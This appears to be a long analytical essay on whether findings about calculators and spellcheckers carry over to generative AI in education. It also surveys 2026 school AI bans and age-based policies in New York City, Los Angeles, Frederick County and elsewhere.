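The calculator and spellchecker studies tested tools that did part of a student's work. A general-purpose chatbot can do all of it, so an older finding applies to AI only if the conditions that produced it still hold. Supporters and critics of the calculator comparison mostly argue about the tools, but much of their disagreement depends on whether those conditions hold.

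### The case for the comparison

Within three months of ChatGPT's release, the Stanford professor Erik Brynjolfsson predicted that it "will be the calculator for writing". Romero (2023) quotes and rejects this prediction in *Why I Don't Buy the 'ChatGPT = Calculator for Writing' Analogy*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has made the same comparison, saying that schools adapted to calculators by changing what they tested and that AI is "a more extreme version of that".

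The Scientific American essay makes the fullest case for treating calculators as a model for AI. In a mid-1970s survey it cites, 72 percent of respondents, mainly teachers and mathematicians, opposed giving calculators to seventh graders. Schools adopted them anyway, and the essay argues that mathematics teaching became broader and more creative as a result. It calls this success a "blueprint" for AI and recommends that teachers design assignments assuming students will use it. The College Board drew a similar comparison in 2023, when it republished Countryman and Wilson's 1991 article. The new introduction suggested that a passage about escaping drudgery and exploring ideas would still make sense with "AI" in place of "calculator."

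The survey shows that many people were worried in the 1970s, but not whether their worries were wrong. The essay also offers no data for its claims that students now understand more mathematics and that calculators are the reason. Everill objects that such arguments suffer from survivorship bias, because they are based only on the version of the technology that lasted. Texas Instruments kept its classroom model limited because teachers wanted it that way. Schools therefore adopted the calculator partly by restricting it, so its history is as good a precedent for limiting AI as for welcoming it.

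### The case against it

Lodge, Yang and colleagues (2023) argue in *It's not like a calculator* that calculators are a poor model for how students will use AI. They sort possible uses of a technology by whether the student uses it alone or works with it as a partner, and by whether it takes over mental work or extends what the student can do (summarized in Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Lodge et al. (2023) on "It's not like a calculator"*). A calculator takes over mental work for a student using it alone. AI can do that too, but software can also adjust the next task to a student's progress or take part in a discussion.

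Lodge and colleagues conclude that no single metaphor covers all the ways students use generative AI. Their title is therefore more absolute than their argument, since a student who asks a chatbot for 252 ÷ 38 and nothing else is using it as a calculator. *Artificial intelligence, cognitive offloading and implications for education* (Lodge and Loble, 2026) compares AI to a member of a group project. Every assignment is now in effect group work, and a student can either learn from the other member or let "the smart kid" do everything.

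*Generative AI is not a 'calculator for words'* (Rodriguez Louro, 2025) lists five differences between calculators and generative AI. Some, such as the treatment of data workers and the demand for electricity and water, matter for other reasons but don't affect whether a child learns to divide. Two are more relevant here. A chatbot can invent things, whereas a calculator gives one fixed answer to 888 ÷ 8. A chatbot also works in every subject, not only mathematics.

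Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues take a middle position in *The calculator analogy*. They divide work with a tool into three stages: framing the problem (input), working on it (transformation) and interpreting the result (output). They argue that a calculator handles only the transformation, whereas a chatbot can handle all three. They still think the calculator is a useful starting point, because with either tool the outcome depends on which stages the student still does.

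### One problem and three tools

Suppose a teacher asks a class how many 38-seat buses a school needs to take 252 pupils on a trip, and wants a written explanation. The table below shows who does each step if the student leaves as much as possible to the tool. The steps follow the account of mathematical modelling in *Connecting Mathematics Problem Solving to the Real World*, by De Corte, Verschaffel and Greer.

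| Step | What it involves here | Calculator | Spellchecker | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | See that the question asks for a number of buses | Student | Student | Tool |
| Represent | Picture pupils filling one bus after another | Student | Student | Tool |
| Choose the operation | Divide 252 by 38 | Student | Student | Tool |
| Compute | 252 ÷ 38 = 6.63 | Tool | Student | Tool |
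| Interpret | Turn 6.63 into 7 buses | Student | Student | Tool |
| Explain | Write down why six are too few | Student | Student, with help on spelling | Tool |
| Check | Compare 6 × 38 = 228 and 7 × 38 = 266 with 252 | Student, with help on the multiplication | Student | Tool, if the student trusts it |

Ordinary rounding happens to give the right answer here, but the school needs a seventh bus because six full buses would leave 24 pupils behind. With 230 pupils, the calculator would show 6.05, which rounds to six, but the school would still need seven buses. A careful student might also notice that seven buses have 14 spare seats, so the school will need an eighth if more than 14 adults are coming.

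A student using a calculator must still interpret the result, and many children go wrong at that step. De Corte and colleagues describe a study of a similar problem with 328 passengers and 40 seats. On an ordinary arithmetic test, only 2 of 20 children gave a realistic answer. When children had to telephone and order minivans for a party, 16 of 20 gave one. Most could evidently make sense of a remainder but did not think a school test called for it. In other studies, warning pupils that some problems needed extra care had little effect.

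Choosing the operation can be just as hard. Year 8 pupils (roughly ages 12 to 13) had calculators for NEMP's *Advanced Calculator Tasks*, part of New Zealand's national monitoring of schools in 1997. 83 percent could find the total cost of three purchases, but only 10 percent could find how much a 15 percent discount would save. A calculator can multiply 53.20 by 0.15 as easily as it adds three prices, but the pupil has to know to multiply.

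A chatbot removes both difficulties. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, gave five OpenAI models 287 word problems, five times each. One model, o3, solved all 213 standard problems every time. It also had a perfect score on 20 problems from the international PISA test. On average, 15-year-olds had answered those 20 problems correctly 41 percent of the time.

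The models did less well on classic problems in which the obvious calculation gives the wrong answer. For example, four 2.5-metre planks can be cut into eight one-metre planks, not ten, because the half-metre ends are too short to use. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, gave acceptable answers to 80 percent of such problems. It dates from August 2025, so teachers can't count on a current chatbot getting trick questions wrong.

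### Whether AI replaces reasoning itself

The bus problem supports the claim that AI replaces reasoning as well as calculation, since a student can use AI to hand in a correct, well-explained answer without thinking about buses. In *Offloading?*, Kirschner distinguishes storing intermediate results on paper, which frees a person to keep thinking, from handing over the thinking itself. A student using a calculator still has to choose which operations to perform, but AI software makes that choice too.

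Losing practice is a more serious concern with chatbots because they can do homework in more subjects. In 1980, a child who did all their arithmetic homework on a calculator still had to write their own history essay and plan their own science report. Today a chatbot can do all three, so the child may not practice organizing an argument in any subject.

However, older tools could already do more than single steps. Voinea and colleagues themselves note that calculators can do symbolic algebra and calculus. If the assignment is to solve an equation, such a calculator does everything except copy out the answer. Even a four-function calculator can complete a whole assignment of multiplication facts. Kirschner's distinction has the same problem, because the essay counts calculators as tools that leave the thinking to the user but also gives calculating with one as an example of outsourcing.

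How much of the work a tool takes over therefore depends on the task as well as the tool, and this affects which calculator studies are the best precedent for AI. In most of the trials in Hembree's and Ellington's reviews, the calculator did part of a lesson's work. A chatbot that writes a whole essay is more like the calculator in Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's experiment, where it gave third graders the answers they were supposed to be learning.

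Students can also use AI for only one step. In the bus problem, they might write their own explanation and ask the chatbot whether a younger child would understand it. Kirschner accepts that students who use AI this way still do the work themselves. Lodge and Loble report a study of 1,445 writing sessions with AI. Writing improved among learners who actively changed the AI's text and got worse among those who just accepted it. But the learners chose how to use the text, and the quality of a draft does not show what its writer has learned.

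A student with a calculator has to choose the operation to get any result, but a student with a chatbot chooses it only if they want to or if the teacher or software requires it. Teachers cannot rely on students to choose it on their own, because the most common message in the Turkish trial was a request for the answer.

AI can also make a student reason more, which a calculator cannot do. Lodge and Loble describe a teaching method in which the chatbot plays a confused beginner. It might ask why the school cannot order six buses when the answer is 6.63, and the student would have to explain that six buses would leave 24 pupils without seats. Explaining something to someone else is a good way to learn it. But students may not go along with this, since many of those in the Khanmigo trial ignored the tutor's help.

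Strohmaier and colleagues object instead that the models find likely sequences of words without picturing the situation, and so do not make sense of the problems they solve. They also point out that computer scientists use "mathematical reasoning" for almost any mathematical task, while mathematics educators reserve "reasoning" for argument and logic. Their objection matters for tutoring, because a chatbot that overlooks the half-metre ends might tell a pupil that ten planks is right. It matters less for homework, because a student who copies a correct explanation misses the same practice regardless of how the software produced the explanation.

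AI lets students hand over every step of a problem, but students who use it may still do some or all of the reasoning themselves. The calculator trials mostly tested what happens when students hand over one step.

### Teaching, practice and the steps left to the student

The reassuring average result in the calculator trials came from classes that still taught written arithmetic and had students practice it. A school that uses AI can likewise teach students to write a paragraph and have them practice in class.

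Homework is a harder case because the assignment is often the practice. If a student uses a calculator for the division in the bus problem, they miss one division but still practise setting up the problem and explaining the answer. If a chatbot writes a student's essay, the student misses practice in choosing points, ordering them and putting them into words. The finding that the tool does little harm should therefore carry over to students who do enough of this practice without AI, but there is no reason to expect the same for students who don't. The lower exam scores in Turkey came from letting students use a chatbot during practice.

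Both calculator reviews found a small gain in problem solving, but this gain depended even more on the work students still had to do themselves. They had to choose which operation to use, and the calculator gave them more time to think about it. Students with a general-purpose chatbot may not need to think about that choice at all, so the gain is a poor guide to how AI will affect problem solving.

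Teachers can try to restore the missing steps through the assignment. Voinea and colleagues suggest an essay task in which students may use AI to explore ideas but not to write the essay. Students must explain their choice of angle in a short plan, write the key sections in their own words, check at least one claim and discuss the work afterwards. This would leave most of the reasoning to the student, but it is untested. A student at home could also ask a chatbot for the plan, so the discussion is probably the most useful part.

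### Tests without the tool, and teachers who can see it

Results from tests taken with AI have to be kept separate from results taken without it, as with calculators, because students who succeed with the tool may not be able to do the work alone. In NEMP's *Calculator Tasks* (1997), 76 percent of Year 4 pupils (roughly ages 8 to 9) got 43 × 7 right with a calculator, but only 18 percent could do it without one. For 24 ÷ 3, the figures were 95 percent with a calculator and 27 percent without.

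Schools noticed such gaps because they kept testing arithmetic without calculators, or went back to it. For example, *Calculators rejected for some tests* (Spencer, 1995) reports that 11-year-olds taking England's national mathematics test that summer did not always use calculators well and were often unsure when they were allowed to use them. The following year's test was therefore to include a paper without calculators.

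Schools can still test students without AI, and in mathematics they mostly do already. But many schools had no such test of extended writing because, before chatbots, teachers could usually treat an essay written at home as the student's own work. These schools now have to create one, for example by having students write in class.

Teachers also used to get around calculators by changing their test questions. Boston University's *Stop Comparing ChatGPT to Calculators!* describes the HP-35, an early scientific calculator that gave its owner an advantage over classmates with slide rules. Some engineering professors banned it in tests, while others asked students to identify the equations they would need instead of giving a result. That worked because the calculator could not choose equations. Since a chatbot can both choose the equations and write out the working, asking students to show their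 method no longer reveals whether they did the thinking themselves.

Teachers could not always see calculators or take them away. They could collect them at the end of a lesson, but by about 1980 most American children could use one outside school, including 75 percent of nine-year-olds and 85 percent of 17-year-olds, according to national figures that Suydam cites. Countryman and Wilson gave up their own restrictions partly because some students had calculators on their wristwatches.

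So this condition held mainly in supervised rooms. It can hold there for AI too if students work on paper or on locked computers. Outside those rooms, schools can hardly enforce a ban on calculators or AI. Unsupervised students could use a calculator only for their arithmetic homework, but they can use AI for other subjects too.

### Checking the answer when the tool keeps changing

Advocates of calculators expected students to judge whether an answer was reasonable. The mathematics teachers' council, in standards quoted in NCES's *Calculators and Computers*, wanted students to decide when to calculate and whether they needed an exact or an approximate answer. But many students could not or did not do these things. Tes lists estimating the results of calculations as a weakness of English 11-year-olds, and the experiments with calculators rigged to give wrong answers show that adults often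 fail to check too.

Schools could rely on calculators because they are almost always right if the student presses the correct keys. A chatbot can be wrong even when the student asks a clear question. Students can still check its arithmetic by estimating, since the answer to a problem that is roughly 240 ÷ 40 must be close to 6. But estimation doesn't help them judge a paragraph about the causes of the First World War. For that they have to know some history, which is why Lodge and Loble argue that AI makes knowledge of a subject more important.

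A student can check a chatbot's solution to an equation by substituting the numbers, and can look up a quotation. A reader commenting on Computational Complexity therefore goes too far in calling the gap between tools whose output people can verify and those whose output they cannot "unbridgeable". Voinea and colleagues better describe the difference in terms of the effort of checking, which is low for an equation and high for an essay. Some of the habit of checking may also carry over between subjects, because students need little knowledge to realize that they are beginners and should look for a second source.

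More accurate chatbots would make checking less urgent, but they would not give students back the practice they miss.

Calculators also changed slowly enough for researchers to keep up. Ellington could test Hembree's results on a new set of trials because four-function calculators did much the same things in the 1990s as in the 1970s. But AI changes "from prompt to prompt, version to version", as Lodge and Loble note, so a school cannot assume that its students will have the same tool that was tested in a published trial.

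### The findings one by one

The table applies these conditions to the main findings on calculators and spellcheckers.

| Older finding | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Students do better with the tool than without it | Yes | A chatbot does more of the task, so the gap may be wider |
| Students overestimate what they have learned with the tool | Yes | Students in the Turkish trial did the same |
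| Children who know few multiplication facts learn more by working them out | Yes for facts; untested for writing | A chatbot that shows the answer removes the same practice |
| Trying to recall an answer before seeing it helps memory | In part | Some AI trials fit this, but making students try first did not help in others |
| Calculators added to ordinary lessons do little harm to unaided arithmetic | In part | Students have to go on practising without AI |
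| Calculator users solve problems slightly better | No | They still had to choose the operations |
| Students can learn the ideas of calculus before the procedures | In part | They must use AI only for the procedures and practise those later |
| People often miss a tool's mistakes | In part | They probably miss them in prose too, but a rough estimate is no longer enough to catch them |
| Learners remember spelling corrections that they notice | In part | A chatbot can point out each error or rewrite the whole paragraph |
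| Years of free calculator use did not make pupils dependent | No | The schools also taught mental methods, and no similar AI project has run for as long |

Findings about how people learn carry over to generative AI better than findings about average scores. Children remember a fact better when they produce it themselves than when a calculator, a chatbot or a friend gives it to them. But the average effect of calculators on arithmetic depended on what the calculators could do and what else happened in the classrooms studied.

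Voinea and colleagues draw five lessons from the calculator research, some of which are safer to apply to AI than others. They say there was no general loss of skill across grades or ability levels, which plays down the small loss that Hembree and Dessart found in Grade 4. They also report that calculators improved attitudes to mathematics. Students may well like AI too, but schools cannot treat enjoyment as a sign of learning, because the English pupils who studied with a chatbot preferred it to taking notes and learned less from it.

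Who benefited from calculators and spellcheckers depended more on good teaching than on access to the device, and the same seems likely to be true of AI. A school with time to discuss each student's essay can find out who understood it, while a school that marks only the finished text may reward the students who left the most work to AI.

With spelling, the same chatbot can preserve a condition or remove it, depending on what the student asks for. A student who asks for a list of misspelled words and then makes the corrections has to look at each mistake. If the student asks the chatbot to improve the paragraph, it may correct the spelling, change the wording and reorder the sentences. The student is then in much the same position as the learners of Spanish whose mistakes Word corrected without flagging them, except that far more has changed.

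Even the Grade 4 loss does not suggest a starting age for AI. It may have occurred because the calculator did what those children were just learning to do. If so, a 15-year-old writing a first history essay with a chatbot and an adult using one while learning to program are in the same position as a nine-year-old learning multiplication tables with a calculator.

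## Age and grade rules for AI in schools today

Many current rules base access to AI on age or grade. New York City has banned students through eighth grade from using generative AI at school for one year. Los Angeles and Frederick County, Maryland, have restricted it in every grade, while China and Estonia give older students access that younger ones don't get. None of these rules requires students to show that they can do something unaided, such as write a paragraph, before they use AI.

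### New York City's line after eighth grade

On 2 September 2026, New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI that students use themselves. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), it covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's enrolment, from classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (roughly age 14). It applies to all software with generative AI for students, including tutoring chatbots as well as general-purpose ones.

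Education Week (2026) reported that the affected products include Amira Learning, an AI reading tool, and software from the education company HMH. Days before classes began, the city still had not clarified which tools schools had to drop, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

New York City Public Schools' notice to families, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, gives two main reasons for caution. Generative AI can interfere with the human interaction and hands-on learning that young children need, and it can let students skip "thinking they need to do themselves". The second reason applies just as much to a 16-year-old writing an essay. Neither reason explains why the cutoff comes after eighth grade instead of fifth, though a cutoff at the start of high school is easy to apply.

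The city has changed its position before. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that the city blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023, but that by May the chancellor at the time was ready to embrace it. The city's March 2026 guidance set no grade limits, according to Taitt in *No AI until high school*. Parents' groups then pressed for a moratorium, and more than half of the City Council signed a letter asking the city to halt expanded AI use in classrooms.

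High school students may use AI in career courses such as computer science, or in one of five pilots. The pilots can take up to 50,000 students, about one in six high schoolers, and a trained teacher must supervise them. The table combines the city's two descriptions of the pilots.

| Tool | What students do with it | Time per student |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Read closely and support claims with evidence | 15 minutes a week |
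| Edia | Practise mathematics with step-by-step coaching, in class only | 20 minutes a week |
| Brisk Teaching | Practise with texts or videos the teacher has chosen | Up to 40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Use AI applications built for an assignment and check their output | 45 minutes a week, for two assignments a term |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Develop an AI solution to a community problem | One class period a week for a semester |

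All high school students also have to take two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, its biases and its appropriate uses. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, remain off limits in every grade.

New York City Public Schools says it is developing a "limited evaluation plan" for the pilots. A coalition of students, teachers, parents, officials and experts will recommend future policy in April 2027. High schools apply to join the pilots, so those that take part will probably be more enthusiastic about AI than other schools. To find out what students learned, the city would need to compare them with students in similar classes that lacked the tool, on a test taken without AI. The effects may be hard to detect, since 15 minutes a week comes to only nine hours over a 36-week school year.

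The moratorium will be even harder to evaluate. It began in all elementary and middle schools at once, together with new limits on individual screen time. Children through second grade should have none, and the city recommends at most 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. If reading scores rise or fall in 2027, nobody will be able to tell whether the AI rule, the screen limits or something else caused the change. The pilots can't help determine the right age cutoff either, because they include no students below ninth grade.

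### Los Angeles and Frederick County

Los Angeles went further on the same day. The district blocked generative AI on its laptops and tablets for an estimated 378,000 students, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026). Staff announced the decision at the first meeting of a new AI committee, which surprised school board members who attended. The committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, largely agreed with the decision but did not expect "a pause for forever".

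Before the block, students aged 13 or over could use approved AI tools once they had taken a digital citizenship course and reviewed the district's policy on responsible use, a spokesperson told K-12 Dive. But completing a course on responsible conduct online does not show whether a student can solve an equation or plan an essay.

The spokesperson said the new restrictions would apply in 2026–27 while the district reviewed how to use AI in teaching and what safeguards it needed. The committee is due to make recommendations by the end of the school year. *LAUSD wants to hear from parents* (Yu, 2026) reported in November that the district will also survey parents, students and staff. A survey can show what families want, but the district would need tests to learn whether students do better without AI.

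At the start of the school year, Frederick County let middle and high school students use Google's Gemini with a teacher's permission. Weeks later, on 7 October, the school board voted 6 to 1 to ban student use of AI from pre-kindergarten through grade 12, Rajaee (2026) reported in *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*. The board had first considered a ban only for younger students, according to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026). Students may still use AI in lessons about the technology and as an accommodation for a disability.

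Board members' objections were as much about safety and control as about learning. One complained that parents had received no warning about Gemini, and mentioned inappropriate AI-made images of students, bullying and bad mental health advice. Teachers also couldn't turn Gemini off on students' devices. Trials of what students learn can't resolve these objections, because a chatbot might teach algebra well and still be unsafe for a distressed teenager.

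Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum, said Gemini was the only tool the board had evaluated that met Maryland's standards for safety and privacy. Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* reports that in July Murphy had also described plans for a local advisory group to monitor AI. A state law signed in May had given districts 120 days after the state published its guidance to complete their own work on AI, according to the University of Maryland's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies*.

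Fairfax County, Virginia, set a lower age cutoff. In July its board banned generative AI for elementary school students, with a few narrow exceptions, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). The table compares the four districts.

| District | Who may not use AI | Basis of the rule | Length | Planned review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
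| New York City | Students through grade 8 | Grade, then task in high school | 2026–27 | Limited evaluation of pilots; report in April 2027 |
| Los Angeles | All students, on district devices | No staging | 2026–27 | Committee recommendations and a survey |
| Frederick County | All students | Task, since lessons about AI may use it | No end date reported | No evaluation reported |
| Fairfax County | Elementary school students | Grade | No end date reported | Superintendent to report on further technology limits |

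More districts may follow. Candidates for Chicago's school board have been signing a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium (Axios, *AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026), and Baltimore parents and teachers joined the campaign for bans in December (Lora, *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools*, 2026). The federal government has left such choices to local officials. K-12 Dive reports that the US Department of Education warned in August against confusing educational technology with consumer technology, but accepted that limits on devices are a local decision.

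### China, Estonia and the age of 13

China's education ministry issued AI guidance in May 2025 that varies by school level. Primary pupils should not independently use tools that generate open-ended content, though teachers may use them in class. Lower secondary students may explore how such tools produce their answers, and upper secondary students may use them for inquiry projects that involve the technical principles. Students should not hand in AI output as their own homework.

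The guidance therefore phases in AI use by both age and task. A primary class can look at a chatbot's answer on the teacher's screen and discuss what is wrong with it, but a child should not ask the chatbot for homework answers. This separates learning about AI from using it to do schoolwork, which a single starting age can't do. But the guidance still relies on school level to decide who is ready, and Chinese schools can't see what a child does at home any more easily than American schools can.

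Estonia promotes AI access for older students. Its national programme, AI Leap, began in September 2025 with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11 (roughly ages 16 to 17) and 3,000 teachers. It combines AI tools with teacher training, and researchers at the University of Tartu are studying its effects. Estonia stages access by grade, like New York City, but aims to reach whole year groups. This makes it easier to see how ordinary students use AI, including those who wouldn't have volunteered, but leaves few similar students without access for comparison.

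UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, suggested a minimum age of 13 for using generative AI in its 2023 guidance. Los Angeles used the same age until September. American privacy law also uses this cutoff, protecting personal information that websites collect from children under 13. That may be a sensible age for consenting to the use of data, but the privacy rule isn't based on when students learn to write an essay or do long division. A school that adopts 13 as a learning rule needs another reason for choosing that age.

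According to LAist, a report by Mark Johnson of the education group Code.org found that four American states had made proficiency in AI and computer science a graduation requirement after issuing AI guidance. Students in those states must learn about AI by the end of high school, but the requirement doesn't specify when they may use it for other subjects.

### Harvard's guidance by age and ability

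A group at Harvard's Graduate School of Education has tried to give more detailed advice than a single minimum age. Its online tool, the Compass Collaborative's *AI Guidance by Age*, came out in November 2026. Users choose one of eight age ranges, from 0–2 to 26–40, and one of ten areas of development, such as numeracy, language and literacy, emotion, or relationships.

Each entry describes what is developing at that age in that area, what early research on AI has found, and how AI might hinder or help. Advice on numeracy for a ten-year-old can therefore differ from advice on friendships for the same child. New York City's moratorium, by comparison, applies the same rule to AI mathematics tutors and AI essay writers through eighth grade.

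To write the entries, the group built a library of more than 5,000 papers on child development, learning and AI. A language model summarized the library's papers on each combination. A research assistant used the summary and their own expertise to write the entry, and others reviewed it and checked the citations. Teachers also tried out the entries and suggested changes. Their feedback probably made the advice easier to use, but it could not show whether children who followed the advice learned more.

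The Compass Collaborative calls every entry a hypothesis because few studies have tested AI's effects on development directly. The researchers reasoned from what is known about children to the most likely effects of AI, a form of inference called abduction. For example, children learn number facts by recalling them, so it is reasonable to expect them to learn more slowly if a chatbot supplies the answers. That argument does not show how large the effect is, or whether a particular tutoring chatbot might avoid it.

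The group argues that schools can't wait for settled evidence, which may take a decade or more, and that choices made now will be hard to reverse. This is a good reason to publish informed guesses, as long as schools don't treat each of the 5,000 papers in the library as a test of AI. The library came partly from the work and reading lists of Harvard faculty, so it doesn't come from a systematic search of the research. The current version mostly covers learners without developmental conditions, and much of the underlying research comes from richer countries.

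Age is also a rough guide to skill within each entry. Two ten-year-olds would get the same page on numeracy even if one knew every multiplication fact and the other knew only the twos and fives. That difference mattered among the third graders in the calculator experiment. The guidance could still help a teacher choose what to look for, but the teacher would have to find out what each child can do.

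### The case for a ban

In November 2025, ten months before the moratoriums in New York City and Los Angeles, *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI* (Friedler and Turner Lee, 2025) argued for a ban from elementary school to university. Friedler and Turner Lee wanted students to stop using generative AI for essays, homework, study help and coding projects until researchers know how it affects learning and schools have adequate safeguards. Their one exception was for classes about AI, where students could learn how it works and when it fails.

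They argue mainly that students gain skills by doing the work, so a correct answer from a machine is no substitute. They also point out that schools took years to recognize the risks of mobile phones, and they don't want schools to repeat that delay with AI. They accept that some uses of AI may turn out to help, but they think students should not bear the risk while the answer is unknown.

Friedler, a computer science professor, says some third-year students who had relied on AI in introductory programming courses stared at blank screens when they reached assignments that the tools could not do. Colleagues call this the "junior-year wall". It fits the trials in which students did worse without AI after practising with it, but it isn't a controlled comparison. Some students got stuck in programming courses before chatbots existed, and Friedler and Turner Lee give no figures on how much more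 common this has become.

Other supporters also stress uncertainty. An editorial reprinted in the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *What other newspapers are saying* (2026) praised Frederick County's ban because so much about AI in classrooms was unknown. LAist reports that a Brookings Institution study, which drew on interviews in 50 countries, concluded that AI's risks in the classroom currently outweigh its benefits. Interviews can reveal problems that a short trial would miss, but they can't measure how much AI changes what students learn.

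A district that bans all student use of AI "until we know" can't run its own trials, so it has to rely on results from places that allow it. New York City's pilots avoid this problem for high schools, but the city will depend on research elsewhere for younger children. A ban also needs to state what evidence would end it. Friedler and Turner Lee don't say how large a benefit they would want to see, in which subjects or at what ages.

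A short ban is easier to defend than an open-ended one. The trials give little reason to think that a ten-year-old who goes without a chatbot for a year will fall far behind, though a well-designed tutor might have helped in some schools. It is less certain how much a ban would harm a 17-year-old about to start university or work. Parents in Frederick County objected that such an extensive ban could leave their children less prepared for college.

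Students can, however, prepare for work without unrestricted access to AI. Friedler and Turner Lee's exception and New York City's two lessons would both teach students something about AI, though two 45-minute lessons may not be enough. Julie Samuels of the industry group Tech:NYC, who supported the city's caution, recommended giving high school students more than an hour a week with AI career tools in future. Students could also learn to question AI's output without using it for their other assignments.

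### AI at home and inside ordinary software

School rules have limited reach because many teenagers already use AI for schoolwork. In Pew Research Center surveys of Americans aged 13 to 17, the share who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13 percent in 2023 to 26 percent in 2024. When Pew asked about chatbots in general in autumn 2025, 54 percent had used one for help with schoolwork, and 10 percent said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

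The last survey used a broader question, so the rise from 26 to 54 percent overstates the change in ChatGPT use alone. The surveys also left out children under 13, who make up most of the students covered by New York City's moratorium. All three took place before the 2026 bans, so they show how common AI use had become but not whether a ban reduces it.

Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, objects that schools can control AI on campus but not at home. In Los Angeles, for example, the district's filtering software, Lightspeed, blocks any website or app that it classifies as an AI tool, including on personal devices when a student is signed in to a district profile. But Dale reports that the district cannot stop students from using AI on their own devices outside that profile. A student can still generate an essay on a phone and copy it out.

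This weakens the case for a ban to protect homework more than the case for one to protect practice in class. Teachers can also change the assignment. Justin Heid, president of the teachers' association in Frederick County, said several teachers were returning to paper and pencil because they feared students would use AI. Students can copy a chatbot's essay onto paper at home, so handwritten assignments work best when students do them in the classroom.

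Inside school, AI is harder to control when it is built into software that students use for other purposes. A filter that blocks ChatGPT, for example, does not remove the AI answers at the top of a search page. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that turning off generative AI across a district is very difficult and may be impossible. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that the AI features in Google Search completed all 180 homework assignments that testers tried, and that parents, administrators and students had no way to turn those features off.

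Google announced in November that schools would have to opt in to AI to use its search engine, according to *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026). The Los Angeles school district said it was reviewing the announcement. Under those terms, a district with a strict AI ban would have to give up Google Search or make an exception for one of the easiest ways to get an AI answer.

Large districts have some influence over companies. Mayor Mamdani told Education Week that the city would work with firms whose products fall short of its standards, and that those standards have to be public. A publisher that wants to sell reading software for 600,000 children has good reason to offer a version without a chatbot. Google's announcement suggests that the largest companies may be harder to persuade.

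Some teachers would rather prepare students for tools they already have. In Education Week's *Google has made Gemini broadly available in K-12* (2026), an educator named Martin says nearly all his students can already use Gemini on their phones, and that what matters is "who is learning to use AI". His argument is fair for teenagers with phones, but weaker for giving a seven-year-old a chatbot in class. Access to a tool at home also doesn't show that a student can learn well from it.

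### Unequal access and students with disabilities

A ban on school devices has the greatest effect on students who have no other way to use AI. When Los Angeles debated its screen limits in June, Mireya Garcia, a mother and grandmother, told the board that her family shared one computer at home, according to LAist. She did not want the children to lose tools that could help them read and learn. She was objecting to the screen limits, but her objection applies to AI too, since a classmate with a laptop and a paid chatbot account would keep both.

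Friedler and Turner Lee say that companies and funders present access to AI as a matter of equity, but that poorer students also deserve equal protection from its misuse. They note that some well-off schools in Silicon Valley restricted phones long before other schools did. In their view, giving chatbots to poorer schools while richer ones protect traditional lessons could widen the gap between them.

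Which side is right depends on how students would use AI. If those with AI at home use it to explain work they have already tried, a school ban puts students without it at a disadvantage. If they mostly ask for finished answers, they may do better on homework but learn less. To find out, a district could compare how students with and without AI at home score on tests taken without it, after adjusting for earlier scores and family income. Any difference could still partly reflect other help from parents who pay for AI.

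An AI tool may give students with disabilities access to the lesson itself. New York City's moratorium exempts assistive technology that the city is legally required to provide under a student's formal education plan. Students with disabilities and English learners also keep other tools they need to take part in class. Frederick County also allows AI as an accommodation.

These exceptions raise the same question as spellcheckers did for students with dyslexia, because a tool that reads aloud helps in a history lesson but does the student's work in a reading lesson. A formal plan can specify which tasks the student needs the tool for. A child with an unidentified difficulty may have no plan, so a district with a strict ban has to identify such children early.

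Stanford SCALE's *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* contrasts the rules for students in New York City with those for teachers, who keep their access to AI. Teachers may use it to plan lessons but not to grade work or decide whether a student moves up a grade. The two sets of rules are easier to reconcile than the title suggests, because students still have to solve the practice problems that a teacher writes with AI.
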